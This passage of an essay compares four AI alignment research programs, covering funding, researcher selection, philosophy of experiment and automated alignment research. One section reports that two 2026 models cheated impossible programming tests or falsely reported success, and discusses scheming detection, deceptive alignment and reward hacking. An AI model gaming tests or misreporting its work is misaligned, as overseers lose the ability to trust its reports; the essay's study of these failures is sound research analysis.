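| Simplicity and deceptive alignment | Led to a position paper and to the work on choosing training data |
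| Jailbreaks that use very long prompts | Not attempted |

Hoogland attributed the unfinished projects to the missing money and to changes in priorities during the research. This is the best evidence in the record that funding affected a program's direction. However, it affected which applications Timaeus pursued, long after Timaeus had decided to run experiments.

The dates can't rule out a subtler influence, because researchers often know what donors want before they apply. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and advised Timaeus informally, praised the team in comments on the 2024 proposal. But having seen several elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, Gleave wanted more evidence than usual before believing this one. A theory group that hears this from a sympathetic adviser has good reason to run experiments, since the same experiment can satisfy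 a donor and test the theory.

There is less evidence about money in the other two programs. Turner cited burnout and a wish for evidence as reasons for moving to the maze network, and mentioned no funder. Wentworth and Lorell stayed with theory through the same years, with the same forecasts and the same dominant funder in the field, so any pressure from these wasn't enough to move everyone.

The order of events is less clear for Resolution. It launched in June 2026, aiming to raise $100–150 million, and announced the grant about a month later. But Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, so the two were probably talking by the end of May, before the launch. Because the founders had already worked together on Timaeus's projects with AISI, the prospect of money may have influenced the new organisation's size more than its research.

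### Who stays on a hard problem

Pressure can also change what researchers in a field work on without changing their minds. Wentworth argued this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

In Wentworth's selection model, two newcomers each get a few months of funding. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly sees no way forward and moves to AI governance. The other works on debate, gets some small but tangible results, feels encouraged and stays. Funders keep paying because these results are easy to see. It is much harder to measure how much either kind of work reduces the risk from AI.

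Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easier ones, and that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problems and 51 on the easier ones. The field would appear to have shifted toward easier problems, although nobody who stayed had switched. Wentworth points out that under this model the easier problems could still be the right ones to work on.

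According to Wentworth, AI companies select ideas in a similar way. If one safety expert thinks racing to build advanced AI is incompatible with safety and another's views allow for some racing, the head of a company in that race will tend to adopt the second expert's views.

Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because newcomers also seem to turn towards easier problems within a project. In the "flinching away" model, a researcher studying latent knowledge notices that an AI might tamper with its sensors. The researcher briefly wonders whether any solution could work without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, the researcher may justify this by adding a simplifying assumption and calling the problem impossible without it, or by saying that the work is only meant for near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

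Wentworth blames recruitment. Many newcomers arrive through student clubs, and Wentworth thinks few of them have the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

A later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Working on an extremely important problem can still be a poor use of the next year if nobody has an idea for solving it. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, the mentoring program that includes Turner's group. Another commenter had noted that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway, so alignment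 may be no worse than usual.

A second reviewer objected to "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents disagree. Wentworth had already partly conceded this by apologising for the unfairness, and had declined to argue in the essay that the field was working on the wrong things. A third reviewer found the flinching model insightful but thought researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

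The objection about psychology is most serious for the flinching model. Wentworth expects a researcher who loses one justification to find another, so any reason researchers give for an easier project can count as a rationalisation. This makes the model very hard to test from what researchers write. The selection model is easier to test because it concerns who leaves and who keeps their funding, which someone could count, though nobody seems to have done so.

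Selection for tractable work fits parts of the record. Turner stopped theoretical work after getting stuck, and quick results with the maze network led to years of work on steering. Open Philanthropy openly weighs tractability in setting a high bar for foundational research on agency, which is the process Wentworth describes and the first reviewer recommends. ARC fits less well, because after a disappointing experiment it kept its ambitious goal and chose a more precise mathematical problem. A sceptic could call random networks the kind of simplifying assumption Wentworth warns about, though ARC has published a list of what random networks leave out.

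Resolution's founders believe that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely empirical, and that urgent work there tends to draw in researchers who join with other plans. They chose to remain independent partly for that reason, but worry that the same thing could happen at Resolution.

### Theory when AI can prove theorems

The argument that theory takes too long depends on the assumption that people will do most of it. As early as 2025, Timaeus expected AI to speed up its theory as well as its experiments. By mid-2026, AI had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and Resolution's founders took this as a sign that automated alignment research might now be possible. ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its own work.

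If AI agents can produce thousands of results, people need a way to discard the wrong ones. Resolution argues that theory helps because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the cases that someone tried. An agent can also tune an experiment until a score improves, but a computer or a second model can check each step of a proof. Resolution argues for using both, so that each catches errors the other misses.

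Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Experiments wrongly pass 20% of the false claims, and attempts at proof wrongly pass 10%. Experiments alone would leave 180 false claims alongside the 100 true ones. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, using both leaves 18 false claims. But if every false claim that survives the attempt at proof also survives the experiment, perhaps because both depend on the same bad definition, 90 remain.

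The second case is close to the main worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Two of its four authors, Irving and Pfau, helped to found Resolution about a month later. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

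Their argument depends on the difference between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a stated theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superhuman one is a fuzzy task that people are often bad at. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to study it, so they have to study substitutes and judge how far the results apply.

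They also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies all find no sign that a model is scheming, and each method would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the chance is at least 5%. An overall assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper reported its own uncertainty accurately.

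Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, including some that no person would make. An agent might, for instance, reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Two models released in 2026 already showed the problem in an obvious form. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

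Most sciences recover from errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after someone had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies: training agents on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, and using scalable oversight to break hard judgements into easier ones. Neither is ready. Debate, for example, splits a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, but it has no good way to recombine uncertain judgements that share assumptions.

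Resolution accepts much of this. In its launch statement, which cites the paper, the founders say they aren't confident automation will work in time. Because their proofs will rest on simplifying assumptions, an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides. They also suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is a fuzzy task.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore reduces some of the work of theory, but leaves the work of checking that the mathematics fits the real problem almost unchanged. Someone would still need to decide whether the mediation and redundancy conditions for natural latents capture what people mean by a concept. In ARC's contest on random networks, by contrast, organisers can score every algorithm against a known answer, but a proof checker can't establish whether a good score has any bearing on a deceptive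 language model.

The new economics may still have helped bring money back to theory. When it announced its grant, Resolution argued that AI could now make real theoretical progress, and that theory offers more sources of ground truth than experiments aimed at improving a score. But Coefficient Giving had far more to spend in 2026 than a year earlier, so it could have funded a large theory group without finding that argument decisive. The grant will pay for a lot of computing, for both AI reasoning and small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution expects some of the best models to be available only to organisations with strong security, which small groups of theorists would struggle to afford.

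## What the experiments changed and which original aims were dropped

Grants and forecasts can explain why a group ran an experiment, but they don't show whether the group learned anything from it or still works on its original problem. The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Ian Hacking offer two ways to judge this, and they disagree about what experiments are for.

### Lakatos and Hacking on the uses of experiments

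Lakatos (1973) argued in *Science and Pseudoscience* that scientists need not drop a theory as soon as a fact contradicts it. When a planet strays from its calculated path, a follower of Newton keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unknown planet that might be pulling on the first. Lakatos called the claims that scientists protect in this way the hard core of a research program, and the assumptions they adjust instead its protective belt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, the hard core alone often predicts nothing. For example, nobody can work out where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws without adding the positions, speeds and masses of the planets.

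Lakatos therefore judged programs by how their theories fared as scientists adjusted the belt. In a progressive program, new versions of the theory predict unexpected facts, and some of the predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men had died. In a degenerating program, new versions only fit facts that people already know.

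A prediction has to be surprising in the light of rival theories. Lakatos didn't put this in terms of probability, but simple arithmetic illustrates it. Suppose a theory gives a result a probability of 95%. If its rival gives the same result 90%, seeing that result multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the rival gives it 10%, seeing the result multiplies the odds by 9.5.

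Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) gave experiments a larger role. Many people credit the book with starting the philosophy of experiment, although Simons and Vagelli point out that earlier philosophers had also taken an interest. In Hacking's account, some measurements determine a constant of nature without testing any theory. Scientists may also investigate something just because it looks interesting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes as experiment having "a life of its own". Hacking believed in electrons because physicists could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge, a reason that didn't depend on any particular theory of electrons.

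| Role of the experiment | For Lakatos | For Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Supports the program if it confirms a surprising prediction | One use of experiments among several |
| Measurement | Supports the program only if the theory predicted the value | Can be worth having for its own sake |
| Method | Supports the program only if rival theories gave no reason to expect it to work | Evidence that whatever the researchers manipulated is real |

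Lakatos would give shard theory little credit for steering vectors, because researchers had already used similar directions to add smiles to generated faces. Hacking would take the vectors' success as evidence that directions controlling a network's behaviour really exist in its activations. But Turner's team manipulated directions and channels, so even by Hacking's standard the results don't establish that shards exist.

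### Did any result overturn a core claim?

None of the four programs seems to have given up its core claim because of an experiment. Lakatos would not consider this a fault as long as the programs also predicted something new.

Developmental interpretability has the best record. Its researchers predicted that adding "almost nested" bracket sequences would push networks towards counting brackets. Those sequences are consistent with both the counting rule and the nesting rule, so without singular learning theory there was little reason to expect this. The program also has unexplained results. Training never took the toy model from the pentagon to the hexagon, and in the small language model the LLC fell during one stage when it should have risen. The researchers called that stage an open problem and kept the theory, much as Newtonians did when observations didn't fit theirs. Some later papers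 use the LLC only to describe the loss near a network's current weights, which Lakatos would also count against the theory.

In shard theory, the maze experiments gave weak support to Turner's one distinctive prediction about them, an effect of straight-line distance. Most of the outside forecasters expected the main finding, that the mouse had more than one goal. Turner's two revisions of the claims about reward don't appear to have come from the maze results. The most serious evidence against Turner's expectation that reward would be a secondary motive came from other groups in 2026. If shard theorists reply that their theory also allows for agents that seek reward, they are explaining a known result after the fact.

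The hard core of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) program is the principle that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation. No failed heuristic estimate can refute this principle, because ARC can always assume that someone will find a better argument. When ARC's method did worse than importance sampling in language models, its researchers blamed the assumption that uncorrelated quantities are independent, which belongs to the protective belt. Their later algorithm for random networks tracks some of the dependence that the first method ignored. It far outperformed sampling in shallow networks, which few people would have expected of a method that never runs the network. It still does worse than sampling in deep networks, but those results can't refute ARC's conjecture about sampling either.

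Natural abstractions has the fewest results of either kind. John Wentworth withdrew the statement that part of the hypothesis was "basically proven" because of the reviewers' arguments, and the failed calculations of 2021 changed the method but not the hypothesis. His 2025 update mentions one promising link to real networks, through commutative diagrams, in which different routes between two points must give the same result. When applied to neural networks, these diagrams have some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations, where most units are inactive on any given input. Researchers already knew that networks often have sparse activations, so for Lakatos this would count only if the theory also predicted something about them that nobody had seen.

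With so few tests, even well-informed readers disagree about how much progress Wentworth and Lorell have made. In a comment on the update, one reader guessed that 10,000 people in history, or perhaps closer to 1,000, had contributed at least as much to our understanding of concepts as they had. Another ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment. Lakatos advised patience with young research programs because they may take decades to predict anything new, and this one is about seven years old.

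### What became of the original aims

| Program | Original aim | Present aim | What prompted the change | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Find the concepts that different minds share, and use them to point an AI at human values | The same plan, perhaps with another target, such as accepting correction | Failed calculations changed the route; further thought widened the choice of target | Still open, with direct tests postponed |
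| Heuristic explanations | Find out what a model knows but doesn't report | Estimate a network's behaviour from its structure at least as well as sampling can | ARC had no standard for a good estimate, and nobody could define the "usual reason" for an output | Postponed |
| Shard theory | Explain how rewards produce values, and instil a chosen value in an AI | Develop techniques that change what models learn and do | The theoretical work stalled, and steering gave quick results | Postponed, with formal theory now an optional project |
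| Developmental interpretability | Detect dangerous capabilities or values as they form, and intervene | Choose training data that produces good structure | New tools gave detailed results without a training history | Postponed, with a version that acts during training planned |

None of the original problems has been solved or refuted. Whether postponing them amounts to a retreat is hardest to judge for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2022, ARC proposed using anomaly detection to elicit latent knowledge. Its current overview lists five ingredients of its plan and marks anomaly detection as optional.

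ARC still considers the problem important. The overview describes anomaly detection, if it works, as a cure for both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. Christiano leaves such work until later because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle. He also hopes to use explanations on another form of the founding problem, which is predicting when a model will stop giving accurate answers, for example because it answers accurately only on inputs it classifies as training.

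The same problem also arises in deciding what behaviour to reward, the part of the plan that ARC has neglected most. The overview's author leans towards an AI that helps people stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to their later judgement. Training such an AI requires a way to tell actions that make the world better from actions that only make the user think so, which is like telling a diamond in the vault from a convincing picture of one. So ARC will have to face the original problem even if it never goes back to anomaly detection.

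ARC has therefore openly postponed its founding problem and explained why. It is starting with the part of the work that it can define precisely. The risk is that ARC will run out of time, in which case postponing the problem will have had the same effect as giving up on it. Even Christiano doubts that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

The change in shard theory comes closer to abandoning an original aim. Pope and Turner no longer put most of their effort into explaining how a given course of rewards produces given values, and Turner said openly at the time that the theory had stalled. Other researchers now study that question with better evidence than Pope and Turner had in 2022. The measurements of reward-seeking in o3 bear directly on it. Turner's group still pursues part of the practical aim, for instance with gradient routing.

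Timaeus's founders changed their tools more than their goal, but their new organisation has set a modest standard for success. In the Sequent launch statement, they write that people would ideally have a proof that a superintelligence was safe before building it, but that we will probably have to settle for much less. They want to understand deep learning well enough, though not completely, to improve how companies train models now and to have better reasons for confidence in later systems. This is consistent with Timaeus's founding plan, which never promised a proof. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out more loudly if their research finds only obstacles.

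### The case for following the evidence

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, argued that much alignment research was too far removed from real systems. He said almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to advance the same way. He respected Christiano but was very sceptical that ARC's mathematics would help. Even interpretability seemed too slow to him, and he compared it to doing basic research with particle colliders to make a nuclear reactor safe when someone is about to switch it on.

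Aschenbrenner also denied that the lack of progress showed alignment was too hard. He estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning as a whole. He argued that a group that small couldn't have built GPT-4 either, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence of the problem's difficulty.

Much of what has happened since supports this view. Christiano's estimate implies a 70–80% chance that existing methods will keep working until AI is broadly superhuman, and most of these methods came from experiments. Other groups have adopted steering more widely than any other technique from the four programs, and Turner's team found it by trying things out.

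But the same estimate is less reassuring than it sounds. Christiano also writes that today's AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. When a critic asked how methods that fail on current models could work on superhuman ones, Christiano explained that a method "breaks down" only when developers can't use it to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. A method can avoid breaking down in this sense even if the model still cheats and misleads people.

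The critic thought current models behave much as they would if companies had trained them only to be useful. As far as the critic could tell, recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in different companies' models, although the companies invest very different amounts in alignment. Christiano was more hopeful about existing techniques, which he took to include adjusting the tasks that models train on. If the critic is right about the incidents, several years of experiments have made less difference to alignment than Aschenbrenner hoped.

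Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on feedback. Crude tricks worked in deep learning because anyone could see whether the loss went down. His example of the alignment problem is a future model that proposes a business plan so complicated that nobody can tell whether it breaks the law. A trick that made such plans lawful would get the same score as one that only made them look lawful, so researchers couldn't tell the two apart by trial and error.

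Aschenbrenner's answer was that researchers should first work out which methods might still succeed when people can't check a model's answers, and then test those methods on current models. One example was a way to detect whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements of what is true. But deciding which methods might succeed is a theoretical task. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger against theory that is never tested on real networks than against the way Timaeus worked.

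If 300 people were too few to show that alignment is intractable, then the theorists, who were even fewer, can't have shown that theory is useless.

### The case that something was lost

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers fell into the habit of justifying each project by its likely effect on the future. Almost any project can pass this test, because the future could go in many ways and a researcher can focus on the scenarios in which the project helps. Money, prestige and the wish to matter then influence which scenarios seem convincing. Ngo calls the result "pragmatic alignment".

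In 2021, a team at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers hearing it described as an alignment project because a model that can look things up should be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

People also argued that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and so slow later, more dangerous progress. According to Ngo, they made this argument in turn about algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit AI progress. If people speed up every input for this reason, no input is left to limit it.

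Ngo also complains that researchers wrongly set aside the attempt to understand intelligence. In 2016 Christiano proposed working on "prosaic" AI, meaning systems that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought nobody could align such systems, and that people would have to understand intelligence much better first. Ngo thinks both sides assumed this understanding would mainly help people build a different kind of AI from scratch. He thinks they overlooked the possibility that companies would build AI without understanding intelligence, and that others could then use such an understanding to align it.

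*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes the loss similarly, as giving up clear thinking about advanced AI to fit the concepts of machine learning.

These criticisms apply more to the field as a whole than to the four programs. Wentworth studies concepts and agency to interpret ordinary neural networks. Murfet brought in mathematics that most machine learning researchers had never used, and Christiano is now looking for explanations of trained networks. All three are trying something close to the option that Ngo thinks people overlooked. ARC is the least certain case. People may not be able to read its explanations, so it could succeed without anyone understanding intelligence better. Ngo, who hasn't studied ARC's current work in detail, worries that it could end up like Christiano's earlier proposals for supervising AI, whose safety arguments had little influence on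 the engineering that followed.

Turner's later work comes closest to the pattern Ngo describes. Even a company that doesn't care about superhuman AI would like its chatbot to flatter users less and resist jailbreaks. Someone would probably have done this research anyway because of its commercial value, though that doesn't mean it was a mistake.

In the discussion of Ngo's post, a member of a small research group in Prague recalled a meeting in early 2023 at which the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of them and carried on with theory. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. This matches what Wentworth's selection model would predict, though it is one group's account of itself.

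Ngo criticised Christiano for working on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, when the real goal was more ambitious methods such as debate. In the most substantial reply, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team argued that good science starts with the simple method. If researchers skipped human feedback and debate then seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the arguing had helped or only the human ratings. ARC's record supports this argument. Its method for estimating rare outputs did better than guessing, and would have looked like a success if Wu and Hilton hadn't also tried importance sampling.

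The same critic argued that practical uses help expose false insights, and that researchers who trust their own sense of what is deep are likely to follow fads. The disagreement over Wentworth's progress shows how hard it is to judge work without such uses. The critic also wanted Ngo to show that practical alignment work had made things worse overall. AI systems could have turned out more destructive than they are, or reasoned in a form that people can't read.

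Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out how the decade would otherwise have gone, and that much of what went well was luck. This doubt is reasonable, but without that comparison Ngo can't use the history to show that the pragmatic work did more harm than good either. The claim about motives is as hard to test as Wentworth's "flinching" model.

Ngo's view of good science is more useful for judging the four programs. Ngo argues that asking only whether a technique works yields very little information, whereas Darwin learned a great deal by looking closely at birds and beetles. Ngo also praises several lines of experimental work, including research on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, so the argument isn't a call to return to pure theory. Ngo and Hacking would both value experiments like the maze project, in which Turner's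 team spent months finding out how one odd network worked. The later contests to find the highest-scoring steering method are closer to what Ngo criticises.

Ngo suggests that people guard against rationalisation by publicly naming the beliefs a decision depends on, and admitting it when those beliefs turn out to be false. Lakatos similarly thought it honest to persist with a failing program as long as its record stayed public. Turner's team came closest to this by recording its predictions about the maze. Christiano hasn't named a result that would show ARC's bet has failed, and Wentworth gave too little detail about the 2022 experiments for others to judge them.
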